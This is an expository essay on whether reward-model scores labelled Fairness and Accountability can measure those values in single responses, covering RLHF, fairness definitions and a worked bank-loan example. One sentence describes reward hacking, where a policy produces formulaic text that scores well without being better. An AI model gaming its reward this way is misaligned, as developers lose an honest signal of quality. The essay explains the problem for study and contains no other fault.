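# Whether fairness and accountability can be scored on individual model outputs

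## Reward scores for ethical qualities, and the objection to them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a prompt. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then score its responses and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some scores are now named after ethical values. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that gives each model output eight scores between 0 and 10, including one labelled Fairness and one labelled Accountability. The system uses these scores to catch and rewrite weak outputs, but a developer could also train a model to score higher on them.

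One objection to scoring individual outputs for fairness and accountability is that it makes a category mistake by crediting text with properties that only other kinds of things can have. On this view, fairness is a property of how a decision-maker treats many people, and accountability is a property of institutions, so a score with either label must be measuring something else. Whether the objection is right depends on what the two words mean and how the scores work.

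### How a response gets a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect judgments about which responses people prefer and fit a *reward model* to those judgments, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn more reward.

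The judgments usually come as comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model working from written principles, reads one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The reward model turns many such choices into a number for each response. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives response y to prompt x. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices:

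P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being the annotator's choice. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is about 0.31 when the chosen response leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by a point.

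The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would change nothing. A score therefore has no natural zero, and a higher one means only that an answer is better than another answer to the same prompt, not that it is good. The procedure also compares two answers to the same prompt rather than the answers that different people received.

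In the last step the reward model guides the *policy*, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt a probability. Training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward for the policy's responses to the training prompts. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that were unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how heavily drift is penalised.

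Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with response A 40% of the time and response B 60% of the time, and training could change this to 80% and 20%. The divergence would be 0.8 · ln 2 + 0.2 · ln(1/3), or about 0.33. With β at 1, the change increases the training objective only if A scores at least 0.84 points more than B.

Developers include the penalty because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a policy trained to raise its reward can drift into repetitive or formulaic text that scores well without being better, a failure known as reward hacking.

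The most important feature of r(x, y) for the objection is that its only inputs are one prompt and one whole response. It doesn't take into account anything else the model writes or anything about the company that runs the model. A score with this property is a *fixed per-response score*.

### From one toxicity score to many dimensions

For years, researchers scored models' language most often for toxicity, using Perspective API, a free service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw opened in 2017. It returns a value between 0 and 1 for a short text. Jigsaw defined toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to filter training text in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. The score does not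 depend on who is speaking, to whom, or what was said before, and in Jigsaw's own early tests the sentence "I am a gay man" was scored as toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tried to lower a language model's toxicity scores in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They filtered its training data, filtered its outputs, and steered its word choices away from toxic text. The automatic scores improved greatly. Filtering outputs alone cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt would be scored toxic from 44% to 5%. But the treated models became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects, and human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing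 Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar damage for African-American English. Welbl and colleagues also pointed out that toxicity leaves out biases that appear only statistically, over many samples, which is much of the objection to scoring fairness on individual outputs.

A single score also doesn't show what produced it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, give the example of a high reward that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. A developer who can see both parts can remove the effect of length. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, adds that helpfulness, caution and brevity often conflict, so a single score sets a trade-off between them that no one chose. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy also has more trouble gaming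 several scores at once than gaming one.

ArmoRM, a reward model built by Wang and colleagues, predicts 19 *score dimensions*, or labelled numbers, for each response. It learned to do this from eight datasets of ratings. People rated the responses in some of these datasets, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rated those in others. The labels include helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty, verbosity, code readability and safety, but not fairness or accountability.

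Most of the 19 scores rose with the length of a response, so the researchers subtracted from each a multiple of the verbosity score just large enough to remove the correlation. A small additional network then takes the prompt as input and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to one. It should give much of the weight to safety when a prompt invites dangerous advice, and to helpfulness when the prompt is a mathematics question. The final reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. The researchers trained the network on pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry loss.

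So the 19 numbers become one again before training. This loses information. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) gives an example of two responses that differ in helpfulness and harm but have the same total. If fairness were one of the dimensions, a high score on another dimension could make up for a low fairness score, unless the designer had ruled that out.

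*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, September 2026) takes the decomposition much further. The researchers had a language model break down the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. This produced 329 rubric items, each describing a single behaviour with its own scale, and the experiments used 89 of them. The reward is again a weighted sum, but the weights are the same for every prompt and the researchers can change them by hand. They then trained a model to imitate the highest-scoring candidate response to each prompt.

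While writing the rubric, they ran into the problem that the objection describes. They concluded that a grader cannot reliably judge discrimination, among other behaviours, from a response in isolation, because a low rating for a female job candidate may simply reflect her qualifications. For the discrimination item, their grader therefore obtains another response to the same prompt without the demographic details and compares the two. Three of the 89 items use comparisons of this sort.

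### Response, policy and organisation

Much of the disagreement arises because "fair" and "accountable" can describe a response, a policy, or an organisation that uses a model.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to advise on loan applications. Each prompt contains an applicant's income, debts, repayment history and name. Each response recommends approval or refusal and drafts the letter to the applicant. One letter refuses a loan because the applicant's debt payments take up 45% of their income, and it names an office that will review the decision on request.

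Someone who calls this response fair may mean that the letter gives a relevant reason and insults nobody. Whether the model's policy is fair depends on other letters too, such as what the model would have written to a person with the same finances and a different name, and on how its refusals are distributed across groups of applicants. Whether the bank is fair also depends on who chose the debt limit and what happens to complaints, among other things. "Accountable" likewise changes meaning with what is being judged. It can mean that the letter states reasons, that the model states them reliably, or that somebody at the bank must answer for the outcome.

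Two different systems could write the letter. An even-handed system refuses everyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. A discriminatory system applies that limit only to applicants whose names suggest a particular ethnic group and allows everyone else 50%. An applicant from the disfavoured group whose debt payments are 45% of income gets an identical letter from both systems. Since the prompt and response are the same, r(x, y) is too.

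Suppose 100 people from the disfavoured group and 100 others apply, all at 45%. The even-handed system refuses all 200. The discriminatory system sends the disfavoured group the same 100 refusal letters but approves the others, so the two systems differ only in what those other 100 people receive.

The last sentence of the letter has a similar weakness. At one bank, the review office has staff who can reverse decisions. Another bank closed its review office a year ago but never changed the letter template.

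### The objection as two arguments

Say that a score *tracks* a value if it rises when there is more of the value and falls when there is less. The argument about fairness then runs:

- **F1.** Whether a decision is fair depends on how it compares with decisions in other cases.
- **F2.** A fixed per-response score depends on one case only.
- **F3.** So a fixed per-response score cannot track fairness.

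The argument about accountability has the same form:

- **A1.** Whether there is accountability for a decision depends on who must answer to whom.
- **A2.** The text of a response does not settle who must answer to whom.
- **A3.** So a score that depends only on the prompt and the response cannot track accountability.

The formal literature gives F1 some support. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) discusses definitions of fairness that require similar people to get similar outputs, or the output to stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. Both kinds of definition compare cases. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms in model outputs, counts against F1. Its fairness score covers signs of unequal treatment within one response, such as different standards for groups mentioned in the text, and excludes statistical comparison across people. A letter that gave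 the applicant's ethnicity as the ground for refusal would presumably score badly without being compared to a second letter. A defender of F1 can reply that this still involves a comparison, since the letter implies how the bank would treat somebody else.

F2 is true by definition, but people can dispute how widely it applies, because some scores in use are not fixed. For example, the discrimination item that Gaebler and colleagues wrote also depends on a second response.

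The inference to F3 can be challenged even if both premises hold, because it assumes that a score based on one case at a time can't carry information about the others. A reward model that contained the 40% rule would score each letter separately and mark down every approval at 45%. Training on those scores would push the discriminatory bank towards treating applicants even-handedly, without comparing any two of them. This works only if somebody already knows the right rule.

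Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, compare demographic groups earlier, when training the reward model. They constrain the model to keep its preference probabilities close to equal across groups, and they prove that fairness in this sense carries over from the reward to the policy. The trained reward model can still score responses one at a time. But the guarantee is about preferences between responses, so equal loan approvals would have to be shown separately.

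The dispute over accountability is mostly about A1. The Accountability score that Verma and colleagues use covers support for auditing, attribution of sources, and acknowledgment that an AI wrote the text, all of which a response can display. If accountability means only these things, A1 is false. If it requires a person or body that can demand an explanation and impose consequences, A1 is true and the label overstates what the score measures. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a measurement captures the concept its label names. The same question arises in audits of reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) cautions that its findings depend on the social benchmarks it uses.

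A2 is harder to deny, but a critic can say that it proves too little, because giving reasons is part of answering for a decision, and reasons are text. Verma and colleagues found that 92.8% of the outputs they tested failed on Accountability, against 3.3% on Fairness, and that rewriting the outputs made the Accountability scores worse. They concluded that the problem has to be fixed in the design of the surrounding system. That conclusion is broadly consistent with A2, but an answer without sources could fail their test even if a fully accountable organisation had issued it.

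## What fairness means and how much evidence each meaning needs

The objection's first premise, F1, treats fairness as a comparison between one decision and others. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have defined fairness in several ways, and their definitions require very different amounts of evidence. Some require records that aren't in any of the bank's letters, so reading more letters wouldn't help a judge apply them. For others, one prompt and one response can contain nearly all the evidence needed.

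| Meaning | What it requires | What a judge must see |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal rates of favourable decisions in each group | Many decisions, with each person's group |
| Equalized odds | Equal rates among people who would turn out the same way, such as those who would repay a loan | Many decisions, with each person's group and eventual outcome |
| Individual fairness | Similar chances for similar people | At least two people, the probability of each outcome for both, and a measure of similarity |
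| Counterfactual fairness | The same chances for a person had they belonged to another group | A causal model of what group membership affects; a counterfactual pair gives a narrower test |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody prefers another person's share | One allocation, and how much each person values each item |
| Maximin share | Everyone gets at least what they could secure by dividing the goods themselves and taking the worst share | One allocation, and how much each person values each item |
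| Fair procedure | Fair steps leading to the decision | A record of the steps |
| Respectful treatment | Nobody treated as a lesser person | The text, and enough of its setting to know what the words convey |

### Rates across groups

Suppose 60 people from a majority group and 40 from a minority group apply to the bank for loans. It approves 36 of the 60 and 12 of the 40, which are rates of 60% and 30%. *Demographic parity*, the simplest criterion in the group parity family, requires the two rates to be equal:

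P(Ŷ = 1 | G = majority) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = minority)

Here Ŷ is the decision, with 1 for approval, and G is the applicant's group. The bank misses parity by 30 percentage points.

These rates could come from the discriminatory system described earlier, with its debt limit of 40% for minority applicants and 50% for everyone else. The even-handed system would approve the same 12 minority applicants. If 18 majority applicants met the 40% limit, its approval rate would be 30% for both groups. Minority applicants get the same letters from both systems, so a judge who read all 28 of their refusals could not tell which system wrote them.

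A judge also needs enough letters. If the 100 applicants are a sample of the people the system will deal with, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about 11 to 49 points. With only ten applicants from each group and the same approval rates, the interval would run from roughly −12 to 72 points, so the data would be compatible with no gap.

Parity has well-known faults as a definition of fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages matched. And if the groups repay at different rates, parity rules out even a bank that predicts every applicant's repayment perfectly. Their alternative, *equalized odds*, compares people who would turn out the same way:

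P(Ŷ = 1 | G = majority, Y = k) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = minority, Y = k), for k = 0 and k = 1

Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, applies the condition only to those who would repay.

The same 48 approvals can pass or fail this test, depending on which applicants would repay. Suppose 30 majority applicants and 5 minority applicants would repay, and the bank approves all of them plus a fifth of those who would default (6 of 30 and 7 of 35). Equalized odds holds because the approval rates are the same in both groups, 100% for applicants who would repay and 20% for those who would default. Now suppose 40 majority applicants and 24 minority applicants would repay, and the bank approves only applicants who would repay. Equalized odds fails because the bank approves 90% of the majority applicants who would repay but only half of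 the minority ones. The letters can be the same in both cases, so a judge needs repayment records to tell them apart, and the bank will never have those for the 52 people it refused.

The case that satisfies equalized odds fails another reasonable criterion, *predictive parity*. This requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in each group, and refused applicants to have been equally likely to repay in each group if given the loan. But 83% of approved majority applicants repay, compared with 42% of approved minority applicants. Better lending decisions would not remove the conflict unless they were perfect. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) discusses proofs that these two kinds of criteria are incompatible when groups differ in their true rates of the outcome and decisions predict it imperfectly. So even with complete records, a developer who wants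 a fairness score has to choose a criterion.

These criteria use at most three facts about each applicant: group, decision and outcome. Hardt and colleagues call them *oblivious* because they don't depend on how the bank reached its decision or what the applicant's other details mean. The wording of a letter doesn't affect the result, and each letter supplies only one entry in a table of decisions. Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations can produce identical statistics, even in the full table, although most people would judge their fairness differently.

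### Comparisons between individuals

A firm can match its approval rates across groups and still treat particular people badly, for instance by deliberately picking unsuitable members of a minority group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore start from individuals. Their principle is that a system should treat similar people similarly:

D(M(i), M(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

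M(i) is the probability of each outcome for person i. D measures how far apart two people's sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. The Lipschitz condition requires that D be no larger than d. For an approve-or-refuse decision, D can be the gap between the two approval probabilities. If d is 0.05 for two applicants and their chances of approval are 70% and 55%, the gap of 0.15 breaks the condition.

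Two letters are not enough to check this, because the condition concerns probabilities. Suppose two applicants have identical finances and each has a 50% chance of approval. The system satisfies the condition, yet half the time it will approve one and refuse the other. If their chances were 90% and 50%, the system would violate the condition, but both applicants would still be approved 45% of the time, and the letters would look even-handed. A judge has to run each prompt many times or get the probabilities from the model.

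The measure of similarity has to come from outside the system. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They describe justifying such a measure as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Much of the moral disagreement is about this measure, since two people can accept the formula and still disagree about whether a gap in someone's employment history makes them a different kind of applicant.

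Yeo and Chen (2020), in *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation*, carried the definition over to text. They assume a function b that gives any single output a bias score, and they require the average score to be similar for similar prompts:

|E[b(C(u))] − E[b(C(v))]| ≤ d(u, v)

C(u) stands for the outputs the model might produce for prompt u. They tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on openings such as "The woman works as" and "The man works as", with 25 completions of each. They scored the profession in each completion on a scale from male to female associations, taken from a separate model of word meanings. Zero is neutral, and the average score was 0.096 for the openings about women and 0.009 for those about men.

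Yeo and Chen's method scores each response, but the unfairness appears only when they compare averages. One sentence about a woman who works as a housekeeper would be little evidence about the model. They also note that the definition would, awkwardly, count a model as fair if it replied to every prompt with the same sentence.

*Counterfactual fairness* compares a person with the same person in an imagined world. A decision is counterfactually fair, on the definition that Kusner and colleagues give, if its probabilities would be unchanged had the person belonged to another group. For approvals:

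P(Ŷ[G←g] = 1 | e) = P(Ŷ[G←g′] = 1 | e)

Here e is everything known about the person, including their actual group g, and G←g′ means setting the group to g′ and letting the consequences follow. Working out those consequences requires a causal model of what group membership does and does not affect.

Their example is car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers crash more often and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but they drive no more aggressively. Suppose a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to that group. A member of the group with a taste of 3 then has an aggressiveness of 2. If this driver belonged to another group, their aggressiveness would still be 2, but their taste for red would fall to 2. An insurer that sets premiums by taste for red therefore charges this driver more than it would if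 they belonged to the other group. An insurer that subtracts the effect of group membership charges the same in either case. The first insurer is unfair even though it ignores race, because it uses car colour as a proxy for race.

Tests of language models usually make a simpler comparison, changing only a name or pronoun in the prompt. Such a counterfactual pair can reveal that a model reacts to the name itself. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) recounts a study in which ChatGPT wrote recommendation letters for fictitious people. It described Kelly as "warm and amiable" and Joseph as a "natural leader and role model", neither of which is objectionable alone.

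But changing the name would not reveal the unfair insurer, because the driver would still have the red car. Similarly, if prejudiced employers have held down a loan applicant's income, both versions of the prompt contain the reduced income, and a model that treats them identically passes. The causal definition requires the bank to correct for that prejudice, but whether the bank should do so is a moral question that the name swap does not address.

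### Dividing goods within one response

Unlike the definitions so far, economists' definitions of fair division often need only one prompt and one response. They concern one allocation of a set of goods among several people, which a language model can write in a single answer.

Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, review this literature. An allocation is *envy-free* if each person values their own share at least as much as anybody else's:

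v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for every pair of people i and j

A_i is the share that person i receives and v_i(A_i) is how much that person values it. Suppose three siblings ask a model to divide four heirlooms, and the prompt lists how much each sibling values each item. The values below come from one of the survey's examples.

| | Clock | Ring | Desk | Painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
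| Ben | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Cora | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the model gives Ana the ring and desk, Ben the painting and Cora the clock, nobody envies anyone. Ana values her share at 12, more than either of the others. Ben and Cora each value their own share at 10 and neither values another share more. If the model instead gives Ana the clock, Ben the ring and desk, and Cora the painting, Ana values her share at 10 and would prefer Ben's, which she values at 12.

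The second allocation still passes two weaker tests. *Proportionality* requires everyone to receive at least an equal fraction of what they think the whole is worth, and each sibling has 10 out of 30. A person's *maximin share* is the most they could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into as many bundles as there are people and keeping the worst one. Ana's best division puts the clock in one bundle, the painting in another, and the ring and desk in the third, so her maximin share is 8. Ben's and Cora's are 10. All three siblings have at least their maximin share.

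A fixed per-response score could track any of these three criteria, using a short calculation from the values in the prompt and the allocation in the response. One response is enough because it includes all the people being compared. These criteria concern fairness in the distributional sense, which is the sense used in the objection. F3, the conclusion that no fixed per-response score can track fairness, is therefore false for this meaning of the word.

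The grader needs to know the values, though, and has to guess them when a prompt omits them. If the desk were worth only 3 to Ana, the first allocation would leave her with 9 and she would envy Cora's clock. There may also be no fair answer. If two people want one indivisible item, whoever goes without it will envy the other, and with more than two people even the maximin test is sometimes impossible to pass. Economists then relax the requirement, for example by allowing envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the envied share. Letting people take turns choosing their favourite remaining item always meets this weaker standard. A grader that ignored these limits would mark down a response for failing to meet a standard that no response could meet.

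### Procedure and respect

Fairness can also lie in how a decision was made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* describes three kinds of procedure that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished. Some guarantee a just result, as when the person who cuts a cake must take the last slice. Others, such as trials, make a just result likely but can fail. In the third kind, only the procedure makes the result just. When a coin toss decides which team starts a game, for example, neither team has a claim to start, so the result is just if the toss was fair.

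A response that names the Blues as the starting team reads the same whether the model chose at random or always favours the Blues. A judge would need a record of the draw, or many responses to the same prompt, to tell which. The same problem arises in more serious decisions. The philosopher John Broome has proposed that when people have claims to something indivisible, such as a scarce medical treatment, a lottery should decide, with better odds for those with stronger claims. A letter telling a patient that they lost would not show what their odds had been.

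Some procedural faults are visible in a text. The encyclopedia's examples of just procedure include giving people an adequate opportunity to put their case and not requiring them to reveal humiliating personal information. A letter that demands such information clearly fails the second requirement. But a letter that invites someone to put their case does not show that anyone will listen, as with the closed review office.

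Respect is separate from outcome and procedure, since a bank could approve a loan by proper steps and still insult the customer. Philosophers who write about *recognition* argue that people suffer injustice when social norms and practices lead them to see themselves as worth less than others, whatever they receive materially. A judge can often find demeaning treatment in one response, and the next section covers rubrics for this. On one influential account, however, the injustice lies in institutionalised patterns that deny some people full standing in social life. A single response can contribute to such a pattern, but a judge unfamiliar with the pattern might not recognise the insult.

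### Whether fairness always compares people

In 1974 the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative from noncomparative justice. His distinction gives a reason to doubt that unfairness consists in how people fare relative to one another, a view that a defender of F1 could still hold after accepting everything above. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, justice is comparative when what one person is due depends on what others can claim, and noncomparative when facts about that person settle the matter. For example, how much pie John should get depends on how many others have a claim to it, unless someone has already promised him the whole pie.

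The two kinds of injustice call for different remedies. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, a reply to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, illustrates this with criminal sentences. Suppose the law allows a judge to give anything from five to ten years, and the judge gives one offender five years and a similar offender ten. The judge can repair the inequality by raising one sentence, lowering the other, or giving both offenders the same sentence somewhere in between. Suppose instead that the law entitles an offender to five years and the judge imposes seven. Only reducing the sentence to five years corrects this error, which can be identified without looking at other offenders.

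The bank could wrong an applicant in the same way. Suppose it has promised someone a loan in writing, the prompt contains the promise, and the response refuses the loan without a reason. That single prompt and response show that the applicant did not get what the bank owed them. Whether "unfair" is the right word for this is an open question.

Broome's theory, which he set out most fully in 1990, holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) illustrates this with Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. Paying them 10 and 30 seems fair, since each gets half of what he is owed. But paying 5 and 15 is equally fair on Broome's account, because the proportions are the same, even though Romeo keeps 20 that he could have paid. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome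 as saying that when claims are equal, fairness "has been perfectly achieved" even if everyone receives nothing. Broome thinks Romeo ought to pay what he can, but for moral reasons other than fairness.

Several philosophers find this too narrow. Brad Hooker argues that a person who does not get what he is owed has suffered unfairness, no matter how others have fared. Wintein and Heilmann combine both ideas in a theory under which Romeo should satisfy absolute claims, those that don't depend on anyone else's, as far as he can, and respect proportion within that limit. Even the payment of 10 and 30 is then somewhat unfair, because Abram is still 10 short.

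Both sides agree that Romeo should pay, so the dispute is partly about which moral failings count as unfairness. If Hooker is right, F1 is false as a general claim, and a broken promise to one applicant should lower a score labelled Fairness. On Broome's view, the broken promise belongs under a different label.

The U.S. Supreme Court's employment decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) is a harder case for anyone who thinks fairness is a matter of final distributions. A state agency required a written examination for promotion to supervisor. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), and of 259 white candidates, 206 passed (80%). The agency then chose among those who had passed, in a way that favoured Black candidates, and promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates. Of all those who sat the examination, 22.9% of Black candidates and 13.5% of white candidates were promoted.

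Four Black employees who had already done the work provisionally for almost two years failed the examination and sued. The state replied that its overall result was more favourable to Black candidates than to white ones. The Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the statute protected "any individual" from losing opportunities because of race, and that good treatment of other Black candidates did not compensate the four who failed. The state could still win by showing that the examination measured skills the job required.

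So a favourable final tally did not excuse a possibly unfair test. But the employees' case still relied on comparing groups. Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that their only evidence of discrimination was group figures, namely the pass rates, so they could not stop the state from answering with group figures of its own. A defender of F1 can use his point, because nobody could have found the problem in one candidate's examination paper, and without the difference in pass rates there would have been no claim of this kind.

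The defender can extend the reply to noncomparative cases by arguing that an offender is entitled to five years because a rule gives five years to everyone in that position, so a complaint about a seven-year sentence implicitly compares the offender with everyone else the rule covers. This may correctly explain why the sentence is unjust. But a judge who knows the rule doesn't need to look at anyone else's sentence, just as a reward model that contained the bank's debt limit could score each letter separately. In *Teal*, by contrast, individuals were wronged but the evidence had to come from groups. F1 is a claim about what unfairness consists in, and it doesn't imply that a judge has to see many decisions to detect it.

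### Group criteria and general-purpose models

The group criteria came from narrow systems such as credit scoring, where the developer knows who the applicants are and what counts as a good outcome. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* argues that these criteria do not apply to general-purpose language models. An approval rate is calculated over a population of applicants, but a model that drafts emails, writes software and answers medical questions has no single population, and its training text is not a database of people. The paper cites a 2021 result by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can perform fairly across every population it might be used on.

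Which characteristics a model should ignore also depends on the task. Gender should not affect a loan decision, but it can be essential to medical advice or to an email about a dispute involving gender, so removing the information for one use damages another. Developers also cannot simply keep such information from the model, because language models readily guess an author's age, location and gender from ordinary writing.

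Individual and counterfactual fairness have a similar difficulty. Individual fairness needs a similarity measure, and nobody has one that works for loans, poems and travel advice alike. Counterfactual fairness depends on causal structure, which researchers struggle to establish for even one task. The paper criticises studies that merely reword a prompt and call the result a counterfactual, because a realistic counterfactual person would differ in more than the text shows.

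A system can be unfair even when each of its components is fair. Suppose the bank requires approval from two models, and each alone would approve half of the 60 majority applicants and half of the 40 minority applicants. Each model then satisfies demographic parity. But if both models approve the same 30 majority applicants and different halves of the minority group, the bank lends to 50% of majority applicants and no minority applicants.

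The word "impossibility" is too strong for the argument. The researchers acknowledge that they did not develop it mathematically and that a new framework designed for general-purpose systems might avoid the problems. Under their reasoning, the bank can still calculate group rates once it uses a model to decide on loans, because it then has a pool of applicants, a definite decision and eventually some repayment records. But the argument does undermine a general certificate of fairness for a model, or a single Fairness score that is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt.

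The paper recommends that developers share information about how people actually use their models and how the models respond, so that outsiders can test them. It also calls for evaluations tied to particular uses and the harms that arise in them, designed together with the people affected. Since nobody could do this by hand for every use, it proposes AI-assisted evaluation, including language models that grade responses against fairness rubrics. It warns that these graders will have their own biases, and that the reward models used in training reflect the values of the particular people whose judgments shaped them.

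## Unfairness that is visible in one response

*Within-response unfairness* is unequal treatment that a reader can find in one response without knowing what else the model would write. Suppose the bank's letter refuses a loan "because people of your background don't pay their debts". The bank's other letters might show how common the problem is, but this applicant already has grounds for complaint. If a fixed per-response score can detect this unfairness, then F3, the conclusion that no such score can track fairness, fails for these cases as well as for the division of heirlooms.

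### From insults to unequal shares

A landlord asks for help choosing a tenant, and the model replies that immigrants are dirty and best avoided. The reply is demeaning no matter who gets the flat, and it is as easy to spot as a slur would be.

An employer asks a model whether a man or an equally experienced woman should lead a team, and the response recommends the man on the grounds that women are too emotional to manage others. The recommendation alone wouldn't show unfairness, since he might be the better choice. But the stated reason is a stereotype, and it implies a rule that would count against any woman. The reason a model gives isn't always what produced its answer, so this response is imperfect evidence of how the model treats women in general, but it still gives an unfair reason for passing over this candidate.

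A college asks for an admissions checklist, and the model writes one that requires one reference from applicants born in the country and three from applicants born abroad. Two sisters who worked the same hours on a market stall ask how to split $300, and the model gives one of them $250 without explanation. In both examples, as with the heirlooms, the response contains both sides of the comparison, so F3 fails even if F1 and F2 are true.

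### What the words do

The remarks about immigrants and women are examples of *representational harm*, which occurs when a system shows a group in a worse light than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) analyse this harm using the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of what people do by speaking. "Can you pass the salt?" has a wording, a purpose (to make a request) and effects (somebody may pass the salt). Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing a group are classed as purposes, while the resulting harm is classed as an effect. Language models have no intentions, so purpose here means what a human reader would take the words to be doing.

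The paper defines stereotyping as presenting the members of a group as sharing a trait that sets them apart from other people and is part of what makes someone a real member. It defines demeaning language as lowering a group by setting it apart, without suggesting what makes someone a real member, and erasure as ignoring differences that matter, for instance by denying that a group exists. The paper divides the three into about three dozen patterns, each with an example sentence, which a developer could turn into a rubric. Some of the patterns are compliments, which a grader that looked only for insults would miss. For example, praising a group for being "so brave in the face of so much adversity" reduces its members to one trait.

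Corvi and colleagues argue that the harm occurs because the output further entrenches a social hierarchy, and they hold that this happens at the moment the model produces the output. That would suit per-response scoring, but it is hard to accept for a response that a developer deletes before anyone reads it, especially if an output gets its meaning from human readers. A grader doesn't need to accept the claim, because it only has to recognise the act from the words and their setting. Other harms depend on what happens after the response. The admissions checklist changes who gets a place only if the college uses it, and Corvi and colleagues argue that some effects, such as people withdrawing from public debate, call for studies of human behaviour over time.

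Corvi and colleagues count "Women are terrible at math" as a stereotype, but not "Sally is terrible at math", because Sally may simply be bad at mathematics, and the sentence doesn't connect this to her being a woman or even establish that she is one. FairPrism, an earlier dataset of 5,000 annotated prompts and responses, counted such sentences as mildly stereotyping. Corvi and colleagues have the better rule for scoring one response, since the alternative penalises accurate remarks about individuals. But under their rule, a model that called every Sally bad at mathematics and never said so of a Samuel would pass every time, because no single response would show the pattern.

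Erasure is even harder to find in one response because it often means leaving something out. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) reviews definitions from earlier work and records what a judge must know to apply each one. Some definitions require knowledge of the world outside the text, and one measure of underrepresentation requires population statistics.

### SHARP's fairness score

*SHARP* provides a score for signs of this kind. Three language models act as judges. Each reads one response and rates three indicators, which the method puts on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse:

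- *Demographic disparity* is different treatment or different standards for groups that the response mentions.
- *Equality-of-opportunity gap* is denying or restricting resources, opportunities or rights because of group membership.
- *Group disparity* is ranking groups, treating one as the norm, or devaluing another.

The judge's fairness score is the root mean square of the three:

F = √((f₁² + f₂² + f₃²) / 3)

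If a judge gave the admissions checklist 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the score would be 0.56. This is higher than the plain average of 0.50 because squaring gives the large value more weight. A second formula combines the judges' scores and gives more weight to the most severe judge. Scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 from the three judges become 0.60, compared with an average of 0.40.

None of this requires a second response, and the researchers state that population-level fairness is out of scope.

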